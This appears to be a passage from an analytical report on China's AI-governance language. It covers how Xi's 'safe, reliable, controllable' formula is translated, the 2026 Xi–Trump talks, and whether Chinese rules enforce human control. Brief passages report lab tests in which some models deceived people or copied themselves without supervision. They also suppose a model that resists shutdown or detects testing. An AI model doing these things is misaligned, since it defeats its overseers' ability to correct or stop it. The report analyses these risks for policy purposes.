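In the talks that followed, Xi called for "maintaining human *guankong* over AI technology" (保持人类对人工智能技术的管控), according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). *Guankong* (管控) combines "manage" and "control", and officials use it for borders, traffic and diplomatic disputes. Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI, discuss its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its abuse.

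In the same talks Xi hoped for a relationship in which "differences are *kekong*" (分歧可控). *Kekong*, still an ordinary diplomatic word in 2026, has its weak sense again here. Xi meant that the two governments should keep their quarrels within bounds.

President Donald Trump was less interested in limits. Before the ceremony, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (2026), in The Business Times, described the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. It also noted that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

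The visit did have one practical result, an agreement between the two governments to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help the governments talk if an AI agent in one country attacked a computer network in the other and neither government knew at first whether anyone had ordered the attack. Stopping the agent would still be up to whoever was running it.

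The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese account of their next meeting, however, "super intelligence" (超级智能) appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, and Xi still uses *rengong zhineng*, artificial intelligence.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The two men met again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) reports one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The quoted phrase is the one from Shanghai. Xi said this at the end of a long list of topics that included Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

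Xinhua's readout reported the sentence as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. A later paragraph sets out what the two sides agreed. That paragraph does not mention AI, and its only new commitment is to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

American accounts of the meeting went further but did not match. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported from Shenzhen that Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi had called for human control. According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Trump told reporters at the White House the next day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint safety rules for AI. He may have meant a general intention to write rules later, which would be compatible with his warning in Shenzhen.

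Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific account that same day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent put the agreement in three ways that are not equivalent:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is super intelligence);
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
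- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every decision, including a drone's choice of target. The second covers only major actions, though possibly from beginning to end. A general could meet the third by approving an operation at the start and leaving machines to carry it out, but this would break the first if the machines chose their own targets.

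"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A person who is told what a system has decided is involved in some sense, but may be unable to change anything. China's 2022 proposal to the UN was clearer on this point, because it required that people be able to suspend an autonomous weapon at any time.

The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions, and Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent may still have described a real agreement, since leaders often agree on things in private that officials leave out of summaries. But without a text, nobody can tell which of the three versions Xi accepted, or whether he accepted any of them in those terms. The nuclear understanding of 2024 was narrower than Bessent's version of the new one, but both governments had put it in writing. Trump and Xi were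 due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Was the new wording only for foreigners?

Xi named a human controller mostly when he was speaking to foreigners, as the table shows.

| Date | Audience | Exact words | Named controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2023 | BRICS leaders | "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable" | None |
| October 2023 | All governments (the Initiative) | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (safety, reliability, controllability, fairness) | None here; humans in a separate sentence |
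| 25 April 2025 | Politburo, on chips and software | 自主可控 (independent and controllable) | China, by implication |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo, on risk | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) | None |
| 17 July 2026 | Shanghai conference, advice to all countries | 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | Humans |
| 17 July 2026 | Shanghai conference, on China's own practice | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) | None |
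| 24 September 2026 | White House ceremony | 始终受控于人 (always controlled by people) | People |
| 24 September 2026 | White House talks | 人类对人工智能技术的管控 (human management and control of AI technology) | Humans |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, in Shenzhen | 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | Humans |

Xi's drafters had a good reason to adjust the wording for Americans. American researchers and politicians use the phrase "under human control" themselves, but "secure and controllable" reminds many of them of the 2014 banking rules and the long quarrel over protectionism that followed.

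A foreign audience does not fully explain the difference in wording, however. Xi used the old adjectives with BRICS leaders in 2023, and in Shanghai he used both wordings within a few minutes, before the same foreign guests.

The new wording also reached people in China on the day of the speech. The state broadcaster put out a video report, and the Chinese military's news site (2026) ran it under a headline that translates as "Xi Jinping: ensure that AI is always under human control". The editors chose this line for the headline even though most of the long speech was about growth and international cooperation.

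Two days later, the Xinhua commentary used both wordings for Chinese readers. Xi had said that AI should be a "trusted tool", and the commentary explained that "trusted" means ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. It used "always under human control" as the heading of a section on what China had done to control the technology, and warned elsewhere that AI might get out of control and harm human well-being.

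Under that heading they listed the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, standards on ethics and safety, and special rules for deepfakes and generative AI. Those rules include the Interim Measures of 2023, which mainly govern what chatbots may say to the public. So these journalists treated the censorship of chatbots as one way of keeping AI under human control. The new phrase names a controller, but at least in this commentary it covers much more than the ability to stop a machine.

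The commentary paraphrases Xi's speech, so it is not an independent test of how officials talk to a domestic audience. TC260's third framework, from September 2026, is a slightly better test because specialists wrote it as technical guidance. It too contains both wordings, with "safety and controllability" in the preface and human control as a governing principle. It seems that the old formula remained in use within China and that the newer phrase was never reserved for foreign audiences.

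The party leadership's domestic texts from that summer add little. On 30 July the Politburo met to discuss the economy and called for improving "the AI governance system", according to the *People's Daily* (2026). The newspaper's summary contains neither the old adjectives nor the new phrase, which is unsurprising in a statement about growth that gave AI governance a single clause.

On the same afternoon, the Politburo held a study session on modernising the armed forces. Xi told its members to step up the military use of "unmanned intelligent technology" and gradually build a military system based on it, according to Xinhua's readout (2026). In the published account, he did not mention human control of AI, less than two weeks after the Shanghai speech and four months before the agreement that Bessent described. Little can be inferred from this omission, because the session covered topics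 ranging from combat training to corruption. Xi did discuss control over the soldiers, saying they must ensure that "the gun" always obeys the party's command.

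## How the formula is translated and what each version suggests

Xi used the same twelve-character clause about AI, 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, to the Politburo in 2018 and 2025, and again in Shanghai in July 2026 when he described what China does at home. Translators have put it into English differently, so a reader who compares the versions may mistake their different wording for a change in policy.

### One clause in five versions

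DigiChina translated the 2018 clause as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xinhua's English service used "safe, reliable and controllable" in its report of the same session, which the news site 东北网 republished as *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018). The agency used the same words in *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (Xinhua, 2025). Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI also used "safe" for both years when they wrote about the 2025 session for DigiChina.

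CSET's translation of Xinhua's 2025 Chinese readout turns the three adjectives into nouns. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* translates the formula more freely, and the official English text of Xi's Shanghai speech uses a third wording.

| English | Translator and year of Xi's speech | How it differs from the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "secure, reliable, and controllable" | DigiChina, 2018 | Only the "security" half of *anquan* |
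| "safe, reliable and controllable" | Xinhua, 2018 and 2025; Concordia AI, 2025 | Only the "safety" half of *anquan* |
| "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" | CSET, 2025 | "Safety" only, and nouns for adjectives |
| "AI development remains safe, reliable, and under effective control" | Geopolitechs, 2025 | "Development", "remains" and "effective" are additions |
| "safe, secure and controllable" | Official translation, 2026 | No "reliable" |

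The nouns in CSET's translation are accurate enough, but they resemble the wording of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, whose Chinese text does use nouns. An English reader could therefore think that Xi used the Initiative's wording at the Politburo in 2025, when he had gone back to the wording of 2018.

CSET also added a footnote linking to DigiChina's translation of the 2018 session. In DigiChina's translation, Xi wanted AI to be "secure" in 2018, while in CSET's he wanted its "safety" in 2025. This difference in wording is not evidence that the party became more interested in AI safety between the two sessions, though it may have, since Xi called the risks "unprecedented" in 2025.

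### "Secure" or "safe"

Wagner and Zhou translated *anquan* as "safe". DigiChina's editors noted that it can also mean "secure", the word they had used in 2018, and that the right English translation is "challenging, rarely perfect, and varies by context".

"Secure" suggests locks, passwords and the state to an English reader. Next to "controllable", it also recalls the "secure and controllable" technology of the 2014 banking rules. An American trade lawyer who read DigiChina's version in November 2018 would have recognised two of the three adjectives and might have expected more rules against foreign equipment.

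"Safe" suggests protection from accidents, as with cars or medicines. It also brings to mind AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including unintended harm. Researchers in that field could read the clause as a sign that Xi shared their worries.

Neither translation is wrong. The 2018 text mentions national security just before the formula, which favours "secure". The 2025 paragraph on risk does not mention national security, so "safe" fits at least as well there.

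But a translator who follows the context has to use different English words for the same Chinese word, so the reader can't see that Xi repeated himself. Always writing "safe" keeps the repetition visible but sometimes gives the wrong emphasis. Consistency probably matters more for a slogan, because people who study slogans mainly want to know whether the wording has changed.

Choosing "security" or "safety" can change the meaning of a question near the beginning of the Shanghai speech. In the official translation, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. In *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), translated by Anthropic's Claude and edited by the newsletter Sinocism, he asks how "safety is to be guaranteed". The Chinese question covers both meanings. The official wording could refer to hackers tampering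 with an algorithm, while Claude's could refer to a hospital program recommending the wrong drug.

### "Controllable" and "under control"

Most translators have rendered *kekong* as "controllable" or "controllability", which, like the Chinese, leaves open who does the controlling. English readers have to guess, and the translator's choice of "secure" or "safe" for *anquan* is likely to influence their guess. "Secure and controllable" sounds like something a government would demand of a supplier, whereas "safe and controllable" sounds like a description of a machine that people can turn off.

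Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in DigiChina's 2026 forum that "control" in this context can mean very different things, such as political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Geopolitechs' "under effective control" is less open, because it describes control that someone is exercising. "Remains" implies that AI in China is already under such control, and "effective" adds a standard that Xi did not mention. "AI development" restores the word "development", which Xi's drafters had dropped from the State Council's 2017 wording. Each change makes the English smoother, but together they make the sentence sound more like a description of government supervision than the Chinese does.

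CSET translated *zizhu kekong*, the phrase for independence from foreign suppliers, as "autonomously controllable", while Xinhua used "independent, controllable". DigiChina generally prefers "independent" or "indigenous" for *zizhu*. CSET's "autonomously" could mislead readers interested in AI, as could "autonomous and controllable" in the cyber-range testing guide.

CSET's version has the advantage of keeping "controllable" in the passage on chips and software and "controllability" in the passage on risk, so an English reader can see that Xi used the same word in both. In its summary, Geopolitechs wrote of "autonomous and collaborative" systems, which leaves *kekong* out of the passage on chips and software.

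### What English readers learned in 2018

*China Daily* and the state broadcaster CGTN both left the formula out of their reports on the 2018 session. CGTN's *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018) covers growth, core technologies and the training of specialists, but does not mention risk. The word "control" appears only once, in a list of AI's new features, where "autonomous control" refers to something AI does by itself. DigiChina translated the same phrase as "autonomous operation".

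Xinhua's English report gave the formula a short paragraph of its own: "It must be made sure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". It also included Xi's demand that core technologies be "securely kept in our own hands". Readers of English-language state media could therefore compare the two demands if they saw the Xinhua report rather than the ones from *China Daily* or CGTN.

The English wording would have complicated the comparison, however. It uses "securely" in the passage about technological independence, where DigiChina has "firmly" and the Chinese does not use *anquan*. In the formula, where the Chinese does use *anquan*, it has "safe". Anyone working only from the English might therefore credit Xi with a distinction that exists only in the translation, between security, which concerned suppliers, and safety, which concerned AI itself.

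Xinhua's editors also cut the passage on social governance from the English report. In the Chinese report, Xi discusses smart cities and the "deep application" of AI in public security after schools, hospitals, care for the elderly and housekeeping, and before the risks of AI. The cut makes "safe" seem more natural, because care homes and housework bring accidents to mind, and it leaves the reader with a more domestic picture however well the rest is translated.

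The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by the technology company Alibaba, put the word "control" in the headline of its article *Develop and control*. The line under the headline is about a firm grasp of core technologies, and the article reports that Xi wanted to keep the technology firmly in China's hands. It also quotes Zhang Lifan, a commentator in Beijing, who thought the remarks reflected Xi's belief in "self-reliance". The article does not quote the formula or mention Xi's warning about risk.

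So the headline was based on the "own hands" passage and summarizes it fairly. But someone who remembered the headline and later read that Xi wanted "controllable" AI could easily assume the two meant the same thing, and conclude that *kekong* meant Chinese ownership.

### From English into Chinese

Translators working from English into Chinese have too few words rather than too many, because "safe" and "secure" would both normally become *anquan*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI systems without a vote on 21 March 2024. The Chinese version of the draft gives English as the original language. Translators cannot render the phrase word for word, because that would repeat *anquan*.

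The adopted Chinese text has 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (*anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai*). *Anquan* is used for "safe" and *kekao* for "secure", while *zhide xinlai* means "worthy of trust". Anyone translating the title back into English without seeing the original would probably write "safe, reliable and trustworthy".

As a result, the Chinese title begins with the same two adjectives as Xi's formula, in the same order. A Chinese official could read the two as variants of one phrase, with the UN version ending in "trustworthy" and Xi's in "controllable". In English, the title and the usual translation of the formula share only the word "safe". The resemblance in Chinese is not evidence that either side borrowed from the other, since a translator who had already used *anquan* needed another word for "secure".

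In the official 2026 translation, "safe, secure and controllable", the Chinese government's translators may have treated *kekao* and "secure" as equivalents, as the UN's translators had in the UN title two years earlier. Or they may have used two English words for *anquan* and dropped *kekao* because the sentence was getting long. The second explanation is a little more likely, because they translated a single *anquan* as "safety and security" in the previous sentence. Either way, English readers do not learn that Xi also asked for AI to be reliable.

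The translation changes the preceding sentence more. In Chinese, Xi says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), a standard party phrase. In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English treats development only as the context for safety, rather than as a goal of equal weight, so Xi sounds more cautious to foreign readers than to Chinese readers.

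The word *anquan* occurs nine times in the speech. The official translators used "safe" and "safety" only in the paragraph on China's own practice, where Xi was describing his government's record. Everywhere else they used "secure" or "security" (once replaced by a pronoun, in "that of others"). This could be chance, or the translators may have thought that "safe" would reassure foreigners. In English, Xi seems to discuss security with other countries and safety at home, although he uses one word throughout in Chinese.

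Chinese organisations face the same choice when they translate their own names. TC260 calls itself a committee on "cybersecurity" in English, but it publishes an AI "Safety" Governance Framework. "Security" and "safety" both translate *anquan* here. An English reader might think that cybersecurity experts had moved into a new field, because the translation doesn't show that the committee's network standards and its AI framework are both about *anquan*.

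The China AI Safety and Development Association also uses "Safety" in its English name. In DigiChina's 2025 forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described it as China's self-proclaimed equivalent of the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up to test advanced models. The English name makes that comparison easy. It is good evidence that the association wants to be associated with those institutes abroad, but little evidence of how much of its work concerns hackers, censorship or AI systems escaping human control.

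### "Manage" and "control" in Washington

Xi used *kong*, the "control" in *kekong*, during his visit to the White House in September 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, he said at the welcoming ceremony that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to *fazhan hao, guankong hao* AI. *Guankong* means to manage and control, and *hao* after a verb means doing the thing well. He used *guankong* again in the talks that followed. Xinhua published English versions of both, in *Full text* (Xi, 2026) for the ceremony and *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) for the talks.

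| Chinese | Close translation | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|---|
| 发展好、管控好人工智能 | Develop AI well, and manage and control it well | "develop and manage AI for good" |
| 始终受控于人 | Always controlled by people | "always under human control" |
| 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | Maintain human management and control of AI technology | "maintain human control over AI technologies" |

On the same day, the translators translated *guankong* as "manage" in one sentence and "control" in another. Both are defensible, since few English speakers would say "manage and control" where one verb will do. They used the softer verb, "manage", where the two countries' governments are in control of AI (first row), and the stronger "control" where human beings in general are (third row).

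"For good" also changes the meaning. In this clause, Xi used *hao* to ask the two countries to do the job properly, but "for good" suggests that he asked them to do it for a moral purpose. He often asks for that too, and the translators used the same English phrase for it in the Shanghai speech.

English-language journalists emphasized different parts of the sentence. Ruberry (2026) opened *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US* with the shared "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". The Business Times quoted both halves and put "Under human control" in its headline. Roll Call's *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026) also mentioned human control in the line below its headline. In China, the *Securities Times* ran a *People's Daily* item under a headline containing *guankong hao*.

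Omitting "control" from the first clause did little harm to readers who saw the whole sentence, because the word appeared a few words later. But they could not see that Xi had mentioned control twice, once by the two states and once by people. A reader of the Chinese headline would have thought of the states first.

### Does translation change what readers conclude?

Testing this properly would require giving similar groups of readers different English versions of the same text and asking what they expected China to do. The examples from 2018 to 2026 are not such experiments, and they support some claims much better than others.

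Omissions most clearly affect what English readers can conclude. CGTN's 2018 report left out that Xi wanted AI to be controllable, so anyone who relied on it lacked the evidence for any view of the formula. The official translation of the "equal weight" sentence is nearly as clear an example. It describes China's priorities differently from the Chinese original, and a careful reader of the English would repeat that description.

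The evidence that the choice between "safe" and "secure" misleads readers is weaker, and some of it points the other way. Wagner and Zhou wrote "safe" but did not conclude that Xi was worried about runaway AI. They said the speech left open which risks he meant, and that a discussion of the most advanced ones was plausible but unconfirmed. In the same forum, Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how consistent the 2025 readout was with earlier party messages, although CSET's English for the formula differed from DigiChina's. Specialists who can check the Chinese, or who have followed the subject for years, are probably hard to mislead this way.

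The English may have influenced Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher who also contributed to the 2025 forum. He listed "controllability" with "self-reliance" as a response to pressures such as American restrictions on chips. In CSET's translation, "controllability" appears only in the formula, in the paragraph on risk. If that is Neville's source, he took a word Xi used about the risks of AI and applied it to China's dependence on foreigners. But he did not say where he got it, and he could just as well have been shortening "autonomously controllable", in which case he read the passage correctly.

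It is also hard to tell whether the translation influenced Geopolitechs' forecast. In its summary of the 2025 session, Geopolitechs translates the formula as "safe, reliable, and under control", and in the next sentence it predicts that China will tighten its rules. "Under control" does make more regulation seem likely, but Xi had called for faster work on laws and regulations in the same passage, which would justify the forecast under any translation.

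Zhang Lifan's comment about self-reliance suggests that translation does not cause every disagreement, since Zhang was commenting from Beijing and presumably did not need an English version. Chinese readers also disagree about the formula, as Yang and Hong did, so even a perfect translation would leave room for argument.

### A rendering that keeps the ambiguity

For most purposes, this version loses little:

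> ensure that AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable

The translation "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" needs a short note: "*Anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against hostile acts or threats to the state. *Kekong* means 'able to be controlled' and does not specify by whom." The slash is ugly, but "safe and secure" would turn three adjectives into four and look like two separate demands. A newspaper that cannot print a slash could use "safe, reliable and controllable" and add that the Chinese word for "safe" also means "secure".

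Translators should use the same English each time the Chinese clause recurs, and different English for other phrases. *Zizhu kekong* can be "independent and controllable", and *shizhong shou kong yu ren* can be "always controlled by people". "Manage and control AI well" is a clumsier translation of *guankong hao* than "manage AI for good", but it shows that Xi asked the two governments to control the technology.

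## What analysts infer from the formula, tested against the rules

Specialists who read the Chinese originals also disagree about what the party means by "controllable" AI. Some think Chinese officials are coming to share many Western researchers' worry that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Others think the party mainly wants AI that cannot threaten its rule. Both groups rely less on the formula than on other evidence, such as scientists' warnings, company promises and the rules for chatbots.

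### The case for overlap

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, bases part of his case on scientists with access to the leadership, including Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper that Gao co-wrote on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Gao and his co-authors warned that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, and that the outcome would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. The paper came three years after the lecture, so it is not evidence of what Gao told Xi.

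In October 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, went further, warning with several Western scientists that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Chinese academics often have more say in policy than American ones, so Sheehan expected such warnings to reach officials.

There is some evidence that they did. At its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, the party leadership called for an oversight system to ensure AI *anquan*. The call comes in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The leadership dealt with the content of generative AI in a separate section, so Sheehan is confident that *anquan* does not refer to content here. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily* called for technology to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose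 large models" (Sheehan's translation). In that article, at least, "controllability" refers to the model itself.

But Sheehan wrote that when senior leaders used the formula over the years, the context suggested national security and "sovereign control over AI" rather than technical safety. His case for overlap therefore rests on other documents, such as the 2021 ethical norms and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which both explicitly call for human control.

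In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI read an essay on technology and national security as suggesting concern about loss of control because its author had repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable". The inference is weak because it assumes one interpretation of the slogan.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, reviewed a report of about a hundred pages by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in *Import AI 422* (Clark, 2025). The laboratory had tested some twenty Chinese and Western models to see whether they could help with biological and chemical weapons, whether they would deceive people, and whether an agent would copy itself to other machines without human supervision. Alibaba's Qwen models were among those most likely to copy themselves. Clark found that the risks tested matched those American companies study in their own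 models almost one-to-one. He also noticed that the laboratory had not tested whether models followed party doctrine.

This shows that Chinese scientists can study loss of control separately from censorship, but it reveals little about what companies do before they release a model. Written questions from the US Congress (2025) cite Clark's own testimony that DeepSeek's R1 model answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, even when the user's intentions were clearly malicious. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but someone trying to make Chinese practice look like American practice would be unlikely to offer this testimony.

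### The case for political control

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, responded to Sheehan, Singer and Clark in 2025. Colville welcomed dialogue about catastrophic risks but argued that China's first priority was control for political ends. Whatever Chinese scientists say at international meetings, a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to satisfy the CAC.

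Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions, partly written by an organisation that helped to draft the content standard GB/T 45654. They show how broadly a tester could interpret the standard's political risks. In them, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. One question to three models proves little by itself, but the result fits the much larger experiments by Pan and Xu and by Liu and colleagues.

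Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues more broadly in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that ideological control and regime security are "core to what constitutes 'AI safety'" for Beijing. American officials who propose a definition of safety have to defend it against courts, companies, unions, journalists and parents' groups. Chinese citizens can complain online about scams or lost jobs, but the party has dismantled most of the independent organisations that could turn complaints into pressure. So even if many people in China would prefer another meaning of "safe" or "controllable", they have few ways to make officials adopt it.

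The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that control over politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that this was unlikely to change. They differ from Colville mostly on how much weight to give newer concerns about catastrophe, which officials have so far expressed mainly in advisory documents.

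### What the Politburo readout can support

Several analysts have drawn more limited conclusions from the April 2025 readout. In DigiChina's forum, Helen Toner noted that it did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI, all of which had become prominent since 2018. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, worked on computer vision rather than the systems behind the current boom. Toner took this to suggest that the Politburo had no special interest in the newer developments, or at least did not want to centre its public message on them.

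An anonymous analyst writing in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the choice of speaker. Both professors who have lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken about its risks, and Zheng had called the technology a double-edged sword. But the analyst thought that the leadership's actions, rather than its words, would show whether it was serious.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou left open which risks Xi meant, but they thought the leadership sounded more concerned than before, partly because the readout had a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents usually have a sentence or two. But the paragraph names no technology and describes no accident or attack, so the readout alone probably isn't enough to tell which risks he meant. Toner's point about continuity is also compatible with a change of meaning, because officials can apply an old slogan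 to a new problem.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expects Chinese officials to support very capable AI as long as it is useful to the economy and has basic safety mechanisms. Some observers assume instead that China will not build AGI, because the party would never tolerate a machine it might be unable to control. If Costigan is right, "controllable" is a condition for building the technology, and perhaps not a very demanding one.

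In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville similarly predicted that when safety and national development conflict, the result will be "China first, not safety first". The main example is open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Once people have copies, the developer cannot take them back or stop others from removing the safeguards. Making such models safer would probably mean restricting access, but open-source technology has been part of China's development strategy since 2021.

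This example also counts against the view that political control always comes first. The government has encouraged companies to publish their models, even though a company that does so gives up much of its power to correct the model's output. Officials have relaxed content rules for the sake of growth before. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the draft generative AI rules of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and output, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version.

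### The pledge of December 2024

Both camps cite the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺), a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed in December 2024. An industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and CAICT, the state think tank, announced the pledge.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the Chinese companies' commitments with those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Both groups promised to "red-team" their models (deliberately provoke them to find dangerous behaviour), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some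 of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

Unlike the Chinese companies, the companies in Seoul agreed to define red lines, meaning levels of risk that they would not accept, and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese companies promised more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models. Without a red line, a company could find that its model resists being shut down, report the finding and still release the model without clearly breaking its promises.

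Colville objects that the companies were probably using *anquan* in the CAC's sense. Ten of the seventeen had contributed to GB/T 45654, which was already in preparation when they signed. Colville thinks that when the same companies promise to red-team their models for *anquan*, they mean much the same thing as testing them with the standard's bank of questions.

Singer's article predates this objection but partly answers it. China often issues a domestic version of an international idea, in the party's own language, before accepting the original. It published its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of advanced AI, in November 2023. A Chinese document written in party vocabulary may therefore still express a foreign idea. The industry ministry's sponsorship also slightly supports Singer's view, because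 the ministry is not China's main censor.

Colville's evidence shows that the companies knew the political meaning of *anquan*, but it doesn't rule out that they had other meanings in mind too. A large developer can have one team testing what its chatbot says about Taiwan and another testing what it says about viruses.

The July 2025 version of the pledge is more informative because it adds a promise to guard against frontier risks. That addition would have been largely unnecessary if the signatories had already been promising to prevent catastrophes in 2024. The original pledge is therefore weaker evidence of overlap than Singer thought at the time, but the addition suggests that Singer was right about where Chinese companies were heading.

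### Three checks on the rules

The government can promise control without requiring it, so the table shows whether each kind of control is legally binding, whether anyone enforces it before release, and whether there is a named test that a product can fail. The main legal distinction is between regulations and technical standards. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) explains that regulators can use China's AI regulations to impose fines and other penalties, while the technical standards are non-binding guidelines.

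| Kind of control | Legally binding? | Enforced before release? | Named test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | For some buyers, such as public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure | When those buyers make a purchase, not when the product goes on sale | GB/T 36630, which has scores but no official pass mark |
| Content | For services offered to the public | Yes, through security assessment and filing | GB/T 45654, which has pass marks |
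| Human control | No general AI rule | No | Only voluntary and research tests |

Content control does best on all three checks, and it has real effects on companies. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) reports that some developers waited several months for permission to launch, while others gave up generative AI and moved into industrial applications. CAC teams have also audited companies, focusing on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. The process has become faster as officials have gained experience. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies filed 64 services in 2023, about a quarter of the total for 2024.

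China's compulsory tests for consumer AI products are separate from its national standards that address loss of control. The tests check for the 31 risks, none of which is a refusal to shut down, and nobody has to follow the documents that discuss loss of control. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, mentions the tests and the standards together, which can give the impression that human control is part of the compulsory process.

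Tests for human control exist outside the regulatory system. Concordia AI runs a public website that compares 47 leading models on several dangers, including loss of control, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The official side has been slower, and the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own when it was starting up, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Some Chinese researchers could test whether a model obeys a stop command, but no authority requires companies to ask them.

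The checks' focus on content does not settle whether "controllable" refers to content, because they measure what the government has managed to enforce, which may differ from what its leaders mean by the word. Content is also much easier to test. An inspector can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and count the forbidden answers, but there is no equally simple way to find out whether a capable model would resist shutdown, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

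The result also depends on which agency wrote the rules. The CAC began as a regulator of online content, so it approached AI as a content problem. But Singer and Sheehan report that the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, while the CAC had only a marginal role. Xi's 2018 speech falls in that period. The content rules therefore show what became the government's most urgent practical concern in the 2020s, but they are a poor guide to what Xi's drafters meant by *kekong*, a word the main content rules do not use.

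### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, Sheehan counted more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI in China. The early ones dealt mainly with information. In the past two years, officials have widened the scope by adding compulsory labels for AI-generated material and measures on job losses and psychological harm, including this year's rules for companion chatbots.

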